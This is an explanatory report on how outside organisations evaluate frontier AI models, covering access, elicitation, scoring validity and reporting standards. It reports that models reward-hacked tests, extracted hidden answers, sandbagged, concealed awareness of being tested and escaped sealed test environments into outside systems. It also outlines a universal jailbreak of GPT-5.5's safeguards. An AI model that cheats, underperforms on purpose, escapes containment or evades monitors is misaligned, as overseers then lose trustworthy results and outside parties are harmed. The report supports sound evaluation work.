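# Third-party evaluations of frontier AI models: quality assurance and evaluator incentives

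## What is a third-party evaluation, and who uses the report?

A third-party evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model or system by an organisation (the evaluator) outside the company that built it (the developer). The evaluator writes a report, which other people use to decide whether to release, buy, insure or restrict the model. Most of this work concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

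Evaluators typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a model and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes several kinds of test. In a dangerous capability assessment, evaluators check whether a model could enable large-scale harm, for instance by automating a cyberattack or helping someone build a biological weapon. A propensity assessment covers the model's tendencies, such as deception or sabotage. In safeguard testing, evaluators try to break the protections around the model, and in a human uplift evaluation, they try to work out how far malicious people could use the model to carry out harmful tasks in real life.

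### Evaluation, assessment and audit

People in the field use the terms "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. Brundage and colleagues define them most clearly. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations operating them. Verification is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment covers work that involves either or both. An audit is a demanding kind of assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

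A team of biologists that measures how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work is doing an evaluation. If the team also confirms the score that the developer published for the same test, it has done some verification. For the work to count as an audit, the team would also have to check what the company's safety policy required at that score, who in the company saw the result, and whether the company put the promised safeguards in place. An audit of a developer may include many model evaluations.

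An evaluation's purpose matters as much as its type. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes three functions. An outside team may confirm the developer's work by re-running its tests or reviewing its methods. It may use different methods to check whether the developer's conclusions hold. Or it may supplement the developer's staff with expertise or with extra staff during a busy period. A team in this third role is closer to a contractor than to a check on the company. The phrase "externally tested" in a product announcement could refer to any of the three.

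### One engagement from agreement to release

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model before its release in 2026. Like most third-party evaluations, this one began with an agreement on scope and time. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI agreed to five business days. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions from an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum. NPR reported that SecureBio cut back its plans and ended up with four business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. The contracts for these evaluations are almost always confidential and specific to the two parties, so readers seldom learn what else they contain.

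Next the developer gives the evaluator access to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets the evaluator's software send prompts and receive outputs. The version matters because an early checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during training, can behave differently from the launch candidate. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Some evaluators also receive a "helpful-only" variant with minimal safety training, because they can't easily tell whether a model knows the answer to a question about pathogens if it refuses to answer.

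The evaluator then chooses its tests. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes this stage as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. Cost also limits the choice. One evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, his team would have had to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

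During the runs, software called a harness gives the model prompts, tools, memory and retries. Elicitation is the evaluator's effort to draw out the model's strongest performance. A model that fails a hacking task without a tool for running code may pass once it has one, so a low score can result from a limited harness or rushed elicitation as easily as from a weak model. Brundage and colleagues similarly note that the worst behaviour an evaluator finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. They also list practical problems with testing someone else's product: tight limits on the number of queries, bugs that appear hours into a run, developers who update the model halfway through, and providers who switch to a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy.

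Besides looking at scores, evaluators need to read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. They cannot tell from a score alone whether the model solved the task, found a shortcut, refused, or never started because the harness broke. These checks are part of assessing validity, the degree to which a result supports the claim someone bases on it.

The evaluator then sends a draft to the developer for comment. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining influence over the conclusions. In practice, the developer may also control which confidential material is published. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, wrote a private report for each participating company (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), and each company could then approve what non-public evidence METR would publish. Companies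 have decent reasons to withhold details that would help attackers or competitors, but this control also lets them shape what everyone else reads.

The public usually learns about a finished evaluation from the developer's system card or the evaluator's website. A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a new model, and it may include a paragraph about an outside evaluation or mention it in passing. Brundage and colleagues observed in January 2026 that Google DeepMind frequently mentions third-party assessments without naming the assessors. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own websites.

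The developer decides whether to release a model. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixes and further testing before release. A worrying result may lead the company to make the model refuse certain requests from the general public, or to postpone the launch. The cycle sometimes works as intended. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the British and American government institutes found safety issues that the developers addressed before launch.

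### How much the evaluator can see

Evaluators can have different levels of access. The table follows the scheme of Brundage and colleagues and adds staff interviews from their longer list of information sources. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the internal values it computes while processing an input.

| Access | What the evaluator gets |
|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and analyse the outputs |
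| Gray-box | A partial view inside, such as the model's written reasoning steps (its chain of thought), the probabilities behind its word choices, or some activations |
| White-box | The weights, the architecture and all activations |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, logs, helpful-only variants, custom further training (fine-tuning), interviews with staff |

White-box access includes everything in gray-box access, which includes everything in black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate, so an evaluator could interview a company's engineers without seeing the weights.

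Researchers define the labels differently. Hurel and colleagues put fine-tuning under gray-box access and count training data and development documents as part of white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues put fine-tuning outside the box. Readers therefore learn little from "we had gray-box access" unless the evaluator lists what that included.

More access generally permits a better evaluation. With black-box access, a team can try only so many inputs, its blind spots affect which ones it chooses, and it may misjudge what caused an output because it knows little about the model's design. Greater access also creates more opportunities for theft or tampering, which is the developers' main argument for restricting it. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, evaluators mostly worked with public-level access and rarely, if ever, saw training data or model internals. Brundage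 and colleagues knew of only one staff interview. Evaluators have since begun to get more access. METR's Frontier Risk Report drew on chain-of-thought access to internal models at four companies, and Abdullahi (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had given METR researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees.

### The evaluators

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

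METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the most prominent third-party evaluator. It measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks, and it also investigates incidents. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), while the leading developers employ thousands. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio applies a published set of principles, which expand on AEF-1, to every model assessment. Its AI team tripled in size in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe's *SecureBio AI*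 (2026). Irregular focuses on cybersecurity.

Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate has focused on national security since 2025.

Commercial firms are entering the field quickly. Vals AI, a start-up that tests how models perform on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026, its chief executive told CNBC. The consulting group Accenture entered through Faculty, its specialist AI business, when Anthropic chose it in September 2026 as its first embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic pays for that work, whereas METR says it takes no payment from AI companies. This difference matters when interpreting their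 reports.

### The people who rely on the report

The developer is the first user of the report, and the only one who can stop a launch simply by deciding to. It needs to know whether the model is ready to launch and which safeguards to add.

Regulators need to know whether a developer is meeting its obligations and whether to act if it is not. Some are arranging their own testing. The European Commission has engaged a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to monitor whether AI widens access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio, a member of the consortium, will spend three years integrating biological evaluations into the Commission's assessment framework. Legislators read evaluations to decide whether the law should require them.

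A customer, such as a hospital group or a government department, must decide whether to license a model and what to let it do. Few customers could test a frontier model thoroughly themselves, so a shared independent assessment saves each of them from having to try. An insurer must decide whether to cover harm from a model and at what price; some now exclude AI-related harm altogether because they cannot gauge the risk. The public decides how far to trust the technology and what to demand of its representatives. In a spring 2026 survey, about three in four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

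Almost none of the people who use the report can repeat the test. The evaluator may have used a model version that the developer never sells, private prompts, and an unpublished harness. By the time anyone tries, the developer may have changed the model. Even the developer may be unable to reproduce an outside result exactly, because evaluators have good reason to guard their questions when companies often won't promise not to train on them. Developers' own claims are just as hard to check from outside. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, which customers have no way to run.

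So the report user has to judge both the report and the evaluators who wrote it, by asking what they did, what they had access to, how competent they are and what they stand to gain or lose from the findings. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that evaluators be transparent about their methods, findings and access and keep full editorial control. Evaluators' allegiances can also affect how people judge them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

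### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, third-party evaluations concerned a small circle of specialists. Then OpenAI's internal agents, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed tests and entered outside organisations' systems. METR documented the Hugging Face incident with the nonprofit Redwood Research and then began investigating Anthropic's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In September the heads of the leading developers pledged to bring evaluators inside their companies, executives signed a voluntary White House accord that included outside auditors, and California's governor signed two laws on independent verification.

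These incidents also exposed a limit of the standard third-party evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before public release. Apollo argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Customers can learn about the product on sale from a report on a launch candidate, but a regulator may learn very little from it about the models the developer is still using internally.

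## What makes an evaluation result valid?

An evaluation result can be valid for one claim but not for another. Suppose a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator could use that figure to argue that the model can complete at least that share of the tasks, that it hacks better than last year's model, or that its safeguards are working. Each claim needs a different test, so evaluators have to decide which claim they are testing before they choose tasks, software or a budget.

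### Matching the test to the claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates these claims and matches each to a harness. OpenAI is an interested party, since outside evaluators test its models, and some of its advice favours its own products. For example, it asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent. A fair reason for this is that many customers also use the models that way. The table below summarises the scheme. "Budget" means the attempts, time, money, or tokens (fragments of text that a model reads and writes) that the evaluator lets the model use.

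| Claim | Harness | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the model can do tasks of this type | The strongest credible one for this model, with the tools a capable user would have | What a capable user would reasonably spend |
| Controlled comparison: model A outperforms model B | The same for both, or a fixed set chosen in advance | The same for both |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a given attacker | Whatever that attacker could build, including custom attack software | What that attacker could spend |

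The scheme leaves out claims about propensities, such as a tendency to deceive. OpenAI thinks researchers still need to work out how the choice of harness affects those.

A single feature of the harness can make a large difference to a capability claim. OpenAI tests its models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. It found that GPT-5.5 did better on them when the harness used compaction, which preserves the relevant parts of earlier work during a long task. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underrated the model.

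In a controlled comparison, the evaluator gives up some performance to keep the comparison fair. The best-known example is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each of its software tasks takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long a model can work alone.

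METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software in January 2026. METR (2026) then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had already measured, and the new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals. Without this step, readers could not have known whether a newer model's longer time horizon was due to the model or the new tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress on its cyber tasks. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI does this to keep results comparable and because success rates without the cap are too high for it to calculate a time horizon. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend, but the capped score doesn't measure the most a model can do.

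A claim that a model's safeguards work should be tested by people trying to break them. When AISI tested the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5, its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that bypasses safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query the company had supplied. The experts used Codex to build a harness that inserted the jailbreak into the conversation and kept it there across turns. A team that only typed in clever prompts might have overestimated the safeguards.

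OpenAI adds that testers with too large a budget can overstate how likely or severe a problem is. This caution serves developers' interests, but it is correct when the claim is about amateurs, because a defence that specialists break after six hours may still stop most people who try.

### Weak elicitation

The clearest evidence that weak elicitation lowers scores comes from tests in which evaluators changed only the token budget. OpenAI reports in its playbook that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's cyber ranges by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million.

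A token cap does the most harm on long tasks. AISI points out that longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first while short ones still get a full attempt. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded that every model failed to complete the range, including those that could have finished with more tokens.

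Larger token budgets also improve results outside the hardest cyber ranges, and outside hacking. The Decoder reports that in AISI's research, models solved about 8% of cyber tasks only once the budget exceeded 10 million tokens, and some tasks required 50 million. On two software engineering benchmarks, success rates rose by about 25% when the budget increased from one million to ten million tokens. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do on cyber tasks.

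An evaluator can detect weak elicitation by running the same tasks at several token budgets and checking whether the score levels off. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, it is a lower bound. GPT-5.5 was still improving at AISI's limits of 50 million tokens on individual cyber tasks and 100 million on ranges. Trying a second harness is a similar check. METR also reviews its completed runs to see whether the model had enough tokens.

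A low success rate can understate risk when an attacker can try repeatedly. In one AISI range, GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker would pay for about ten attempts per success on average, and whether that is expensive depends on the attacker. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost of each success alongside the success rate.

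### Reward hacking

Reward hacking usually raises the score, because the model gets credit for a task without showing the ability the task was supposed to measure. For example, according to OpenAI, METR's first pass would have given GPT-5.4 a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR adjusted for them.

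METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

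METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three treatments of the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

None of these three ways to score cheating is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and it also regards its task suite as unreliable above 16 hours.

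METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers and is not the result of METR's time-horizon test.

AISI found the same behaviour when it tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cyber tasks in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. All five tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Evaluators can't find these cases by asking the model. When AISI asked afterwards, the models said in less than half of cases that their cheating was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating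 cheated*. AISI also found that models often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought.

The evaluator therefore has to check what the model did. METR uses keyword searches and language models to find suspicious runs in its transcripts, and its staff look for more by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide which to re-score. But METR believes that the harness prompts and the exact wording of the task can change how often a model cheats, so the rates that different evaluators measure may not match.

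### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

A refusal lowers a capability score even if the model could have done the task. In a safeguard test, a refusal is the outcome the developer wants, so evaluators have to decide how to count refusals based on the claim they are testing. They can find refusals by searching transcripts for typical phrases and checking a sample by hand.

The best remedy for refusals is to test a version of the model that refuses less, such as a helpful-only variant. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had two versions of GPT-5.5 for its cyber tests, and its experts used the one with reduced refusals when the launch version refused. For its assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio used checkpoints with the biological content filter off. These results reflect the underlying model more than the product, which has the filter on.

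Contamination raises a model's score because the tasks, the answers or close variants of them were in its training data, or because it can look them up during the test. Public benchmarks are the most exposed. An evaluator can check whether the model reproduces details of a task that the test hasn't yet shown it, and can switch off internet access if the task doesn't need it. Private or newly written tasks are safer still. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen before, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

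Broken tasks mostly lower the score. A file may be missing, a tool may fail, or the scoring software may require a detail that the instructions never mentioned. Some broken tasks raise the score, for example when someone has left the answer in a folder the model can open. Evaluators can catch many of these faults by reading the transcripts of failed runs, especially on tasks that every model fails, and by having people attempt the tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks, mainly to measure how long they take, which also shows that the tasks are possible.

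### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging lowers a capability score and is hard to distinguish from inability because both produce wrong answers. Apollo Research tests for it by comparing a model's scores under two conditions. In one, the model is told that a high score could lead its developers to remove its abilities or block its release. In the other, it is given no such reason to do badly. If the score is lower in the first condition, the model was probably sandbagging.

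In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo Research also found evidence of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in a snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not sandbag on any of the relevant tasks. On one of them, it got 99.6% of the answers right even though it had an incentive to score below 50%. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning, which showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising a test of its alignment in 52% of the samples with the incentive and 0% of those without it. In some of the samples with the incentive, the model explicitly called the exercise a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

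This makes the 99.6% much harder to interpret. The model may not have been inclined to sandbag, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. The 0% in the other condition suggests that the model recognised the test from the incentive, the main thing that had changed. Apollo would need a scenario that the model didn't recognise as a test to find out what it would do when the stakes seemed real.

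Evaluation awareness can bias a score in either direction. In a test of propensities, it probably makes the model look safer than it is, because the model can infer which answer the evaluator would prefer. In a capability test, it may lead the model to sandbag, or to put extra effort into whatever it expects the scorer to reward. Awareness also seems to be rising. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of it in 11.7% of samples from a pre-release version of GPT-5.3-Codex, 17.3% from a pre-release version of GPT-5.4, and 22.1% from GPT-5.5. A month later, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had observed.

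These figures count only awareness that a model states. When Apollo found a lower rate in GPT-5.6 Sol, it warned that the model might be less aware of being tested or just show its awareness less, according to Forkast. Forkast concludes that the model has learned not to state its awareness. The evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor at the same level of effort. That is consistent with Forkast's conclusion but doesn't establish it, since a model can also think about how it will be graded on ordinary work.

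METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to evade detection. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a clean result on a propensity test is now weak evidence that a model behaves well. METR thinks that evaluators can distinguish good behaviour from evasion only with deep access to a developer's internal systems, which the usual pre-release test does not provide.

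### A worked example

These hazards often occur together. Suppose a model passes 20 of an evaluator's 50 tasks, for a headline score of 40%. Reviewers read the transcripts and find that 6 of the passes were reward hacks. Of the 30 failures, 5 were refusals and 4 were on broken tasks that nobody could have solved. This leaves 14 genuine passes and 21 genuine failures.

The evaluator now has several defensible ways to calculate the score:

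| Method | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first scored | 20 of 50 | 40% | 28 to 54% |
| Hacks count as failures, broken tasks removed | 14 of 46 | 30% | 19 to 45% |
| As in the 30% row, but refusals removed as well | 14 of 41 | 34% | 22 to 49% |
| As in the 30% row, but refusals count as passes | 19 of 46 | 41% | 28 to 56% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions in small samples. If p is the observed score, n the number of tasks and z is 1.96, the interval is:

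(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 14 passes out of 46, this gives a midpoint of 32% and a margin of 13 points on either side.

The best method depends on the claim. A customer who wants to know how often the product will complete such tasks should use the 30% figure, because a refusal is as useless to the customer as a failure. A government that wants to know what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards should consider the range from 30% to 41%. The upper figure assumes the model would have succeeded at every task it refused, which is unlikely but possible. If the model could also have solved all six tasks it hacked, the upper figure would be 25 out of 46, or 54%.

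The headline score of 40% and the adjusted score of 41% are close only by coincidence. The evaluator removed six hacks, added five refusals and dropped four tasks, and these changes nearly cancelled out. Two evaluators could therefore both report "about 40%" and mean quite different things.

More tasks would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to count. With ten times as many tasks in the same proportions, the interval around 30% would shrink to between 26% and 35%, but the evaluator would still have to choose between 30% and 41%. The formula accounts only for random variation in which tasks were selected, and it assumes that they are a random sample of the kind the evaluator cares about. It does not account for hacks that the reviewers missed.

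### The recommended procedure

Government institutes have begun to agree on how evaluators should guard against these problems. NIST published a draft, NIST AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, then built on the draft in *Best Practice*, its first guidance for third-party evaluators.

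Before running anything, evaluators should write down why they are testing the model, exactly what they want to measure (such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions), and what this leaves out. The network regards preregistration as best practice, which here means agreeing on the experiments and even a draft of the report before the model arrives. Deciding in advance how to count refusals, for example, keeps evaluators from being tempted to choose the more striking figure later.

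When choosing benchmarks, evaluators should inspect the questions by hand where possible and check that the difficulty suits the models, since a benchmark can't distinguish between leading models if they all score near the top. They should also consider whether the questions may have appeared in the models' training data and whether there are enough questions to detect a difference large enough to matter.

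Evaluators then design the protocol, which covers the prompts, settings and scoring. The network takes three principles from NIST AI 800-2: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles can conflict. A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, so identical prompts can make a comparison less fair. The network handles this by always keeping the scoring the same and choosing how far to standardise the prompts based on the evaluation's purpose.

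The most specific advice concerns elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. If an evaluator adjusts the prompts until the score on a set of questions goes up, and then reports that score, the result partly reflects how long they kept adjusting. The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score only.

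This makes the final score less precise. In the 50-task example, it would leave at most 15 tasks for that score, and 6 passes out of 15 would have a 95% interval of about 20 to 64%. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. A small evaluator with few private questions may still have to choose between a biased score and a very imprecise one.

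Evaluators should run a few questions first to find bugs before they pay for the full test. They should ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary even at settings that are supposed to remove randomness. If another language model grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. They also need to keep full logs and record the model version, the provider and the settings.

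How evaluators combine repeated attempts also matters. On AISI's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on a single attempt and 90.5% when one success in five attempts was enough. The higher figure may be more relevant to a company worried about a patient attacker, while the lower one is more relevant to a customer who needs the right answer the first time.

Evaluators should keep debugging throughout an evaluation. They should read transcripts, particularly from failed or odd runs, and use automated scanners for the rest after checking the scanners against human judgements. They should also compare early results with scores published by the developer or other evaluators. A large gap may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model, but it could equally mean that the developer's score is wrong, so evaluators should investigate the gap before drawing conclusions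 from it.

The guidance covers only existing automated tests, and leaves out how to build new ones or interpret the results. It also excludes safeguard tests, propensity tests, human uplift studies and tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Most of the cases in which METR, AISI and Apollo had problems belong to these categories. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents in its next round of work.

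Small evaluators also need to know which steps they can skip, and the network calls this an open question. The French member institute suggests starting with the decision the evaluation will inform and asking which results would change it. A quick test can then show whether a longer one is worthwhile.

### From the test to real use

No procedure can yet guarantee that a result will carry over from the test to real use. METR gives several reasons why a model with an eight-hour time horizon can't do a professional's eight hours of work. The human times in its tests come from people with little prior knowledge of the project, whereas an employee knows the code and the colleagues. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Unlike most work, they also have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. In METR's follow-up research, models did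 substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

An average can also hide a pattern that matters to a customer. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A customer with a two-hour job can't tell from the time horizon which group the job falls into. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) raises the issue of agents' reliability.

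In NIST AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a statistical model to estimate how accurately they would answer more questions of the same kind. A hospital couldn't use these estimates to predict how a model would do with its patients if their problems are unlike the benchmark questions.

In cybersecurity, differences between the test and the real world can make a result overstate or understate a model's abilities. AISI's ranges leave out many features of real networks, including defensive tools, so a model that succeeds on one might fail against a company with a competent security team. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about GPT-5.5 to small, weakly defended networks that the attacker had already entered. Some of AISI's tasks are also now too easy to reveal the limits of the best models. The longest in its suite of individual cyber tasks takes 12 hours, and AISI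 found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest ones nearly every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap.

The model under test may also differ from the one on sale. To measure maximum capability, AISI has given models internet access and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off, and it acknowledges that the public does not get models in this form. Such a test is valid for claims about the underlying model, but claims about the product also require testing the safeguards customers will encounter. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI found the jailbreak, but a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied prevented AISI from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

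## How can a reader judge an evaluation report?

Readers can check for the problems described above only if the evaluators disclose how they ran the test. Researchers have developed two main tools for grading that disclosure, Audit Cards and STREAM. Both measure reporting quality (how fully a report discloses what the evaluators did) rather than execution quality (how well they did it).

### Audit Cards

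*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) is a template for reporting the context a reader needs to interpret a result. It is based on 25 earlier papers on evaluating and auditing AI and was then refined through interviews with experts.

The template's three principles apply to every part of a report. Evaluators should justify their choices, such as their choice of test. They should state their assumptions, for example that a model that answers questions about laboratory work could also help someone in a laboratory. They should also acknowledge the limitations of their findings.

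It also has six features:

| Feature | What the reader should learn |
|---|---|
| Who | The evaluators' expertise, experience and background |
| What | The model version, the scope of the test, the threats it concerns, and what would make the result out of date |
| How | The set-up, why it measures the capability in question, and how to interpret the scores |
| Access and resources | What the evaluators could see and use, and how much time, money and computing power they had |
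| Integrity | How the evaluators got the job, who paid them, their conflicts of interest, and the terms of their contract |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the work, how outsiders can send corrections, and what the key terms mean |

A grader gives each principle and feature 0 points if the report leaves it out, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The points depend only on disclosure, so an evaluator who admits that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies this, gets the full 2 points for review.

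Staufer and colleagues graded 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, and the mean score was 0.86 out of 2. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15). Only 3 of the 20 gave any details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were mostly about the people who took the test for comparison with the model. No report stated what would make its findings obsolete.

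The sample includes 13 reports by developers and 7 by third parties. Based on the paper's average for each report, the third-party reports scored about 0.98 and the developer reports about 0.80. The table below breaks this down using the paper's individual scores.

| Component | Developers (13 reports) | Third parties (7 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Justifications | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| Assumptions | 0.62 | 0.57 |
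| Limitations | 1.08 | 1.71 |
| Who | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| What | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| How | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Access and resources | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0 |
| Review and communication | 0.92 | 1.43 |

This sample is too small to show that third parties generally disclose more. All seven third-party reports came from METR, Apollo Research and AISI, which wrote two of them with its American counterpart. Two of the developers' reports, from Mistral and DeepSeek, scored 0.22 each, and without them the developers' average rises to 0.91. The highest score in the sample, 1.44, went to a developer's report, Google's paper on Gemini 1.5.

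The zero for integrity is harder to dismiss, because all seven third-party reports scored 0. None of them disclosed who paid for the work or what the contract allowed the evaluators to publish. One expert interviewed by Staufer and colleagues, who worked at a developer, suggested that evaluators leave out such details because they are short of time or believe that the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, of which only 8 called for disclosures about integrity and only 2 for disclosures about access.

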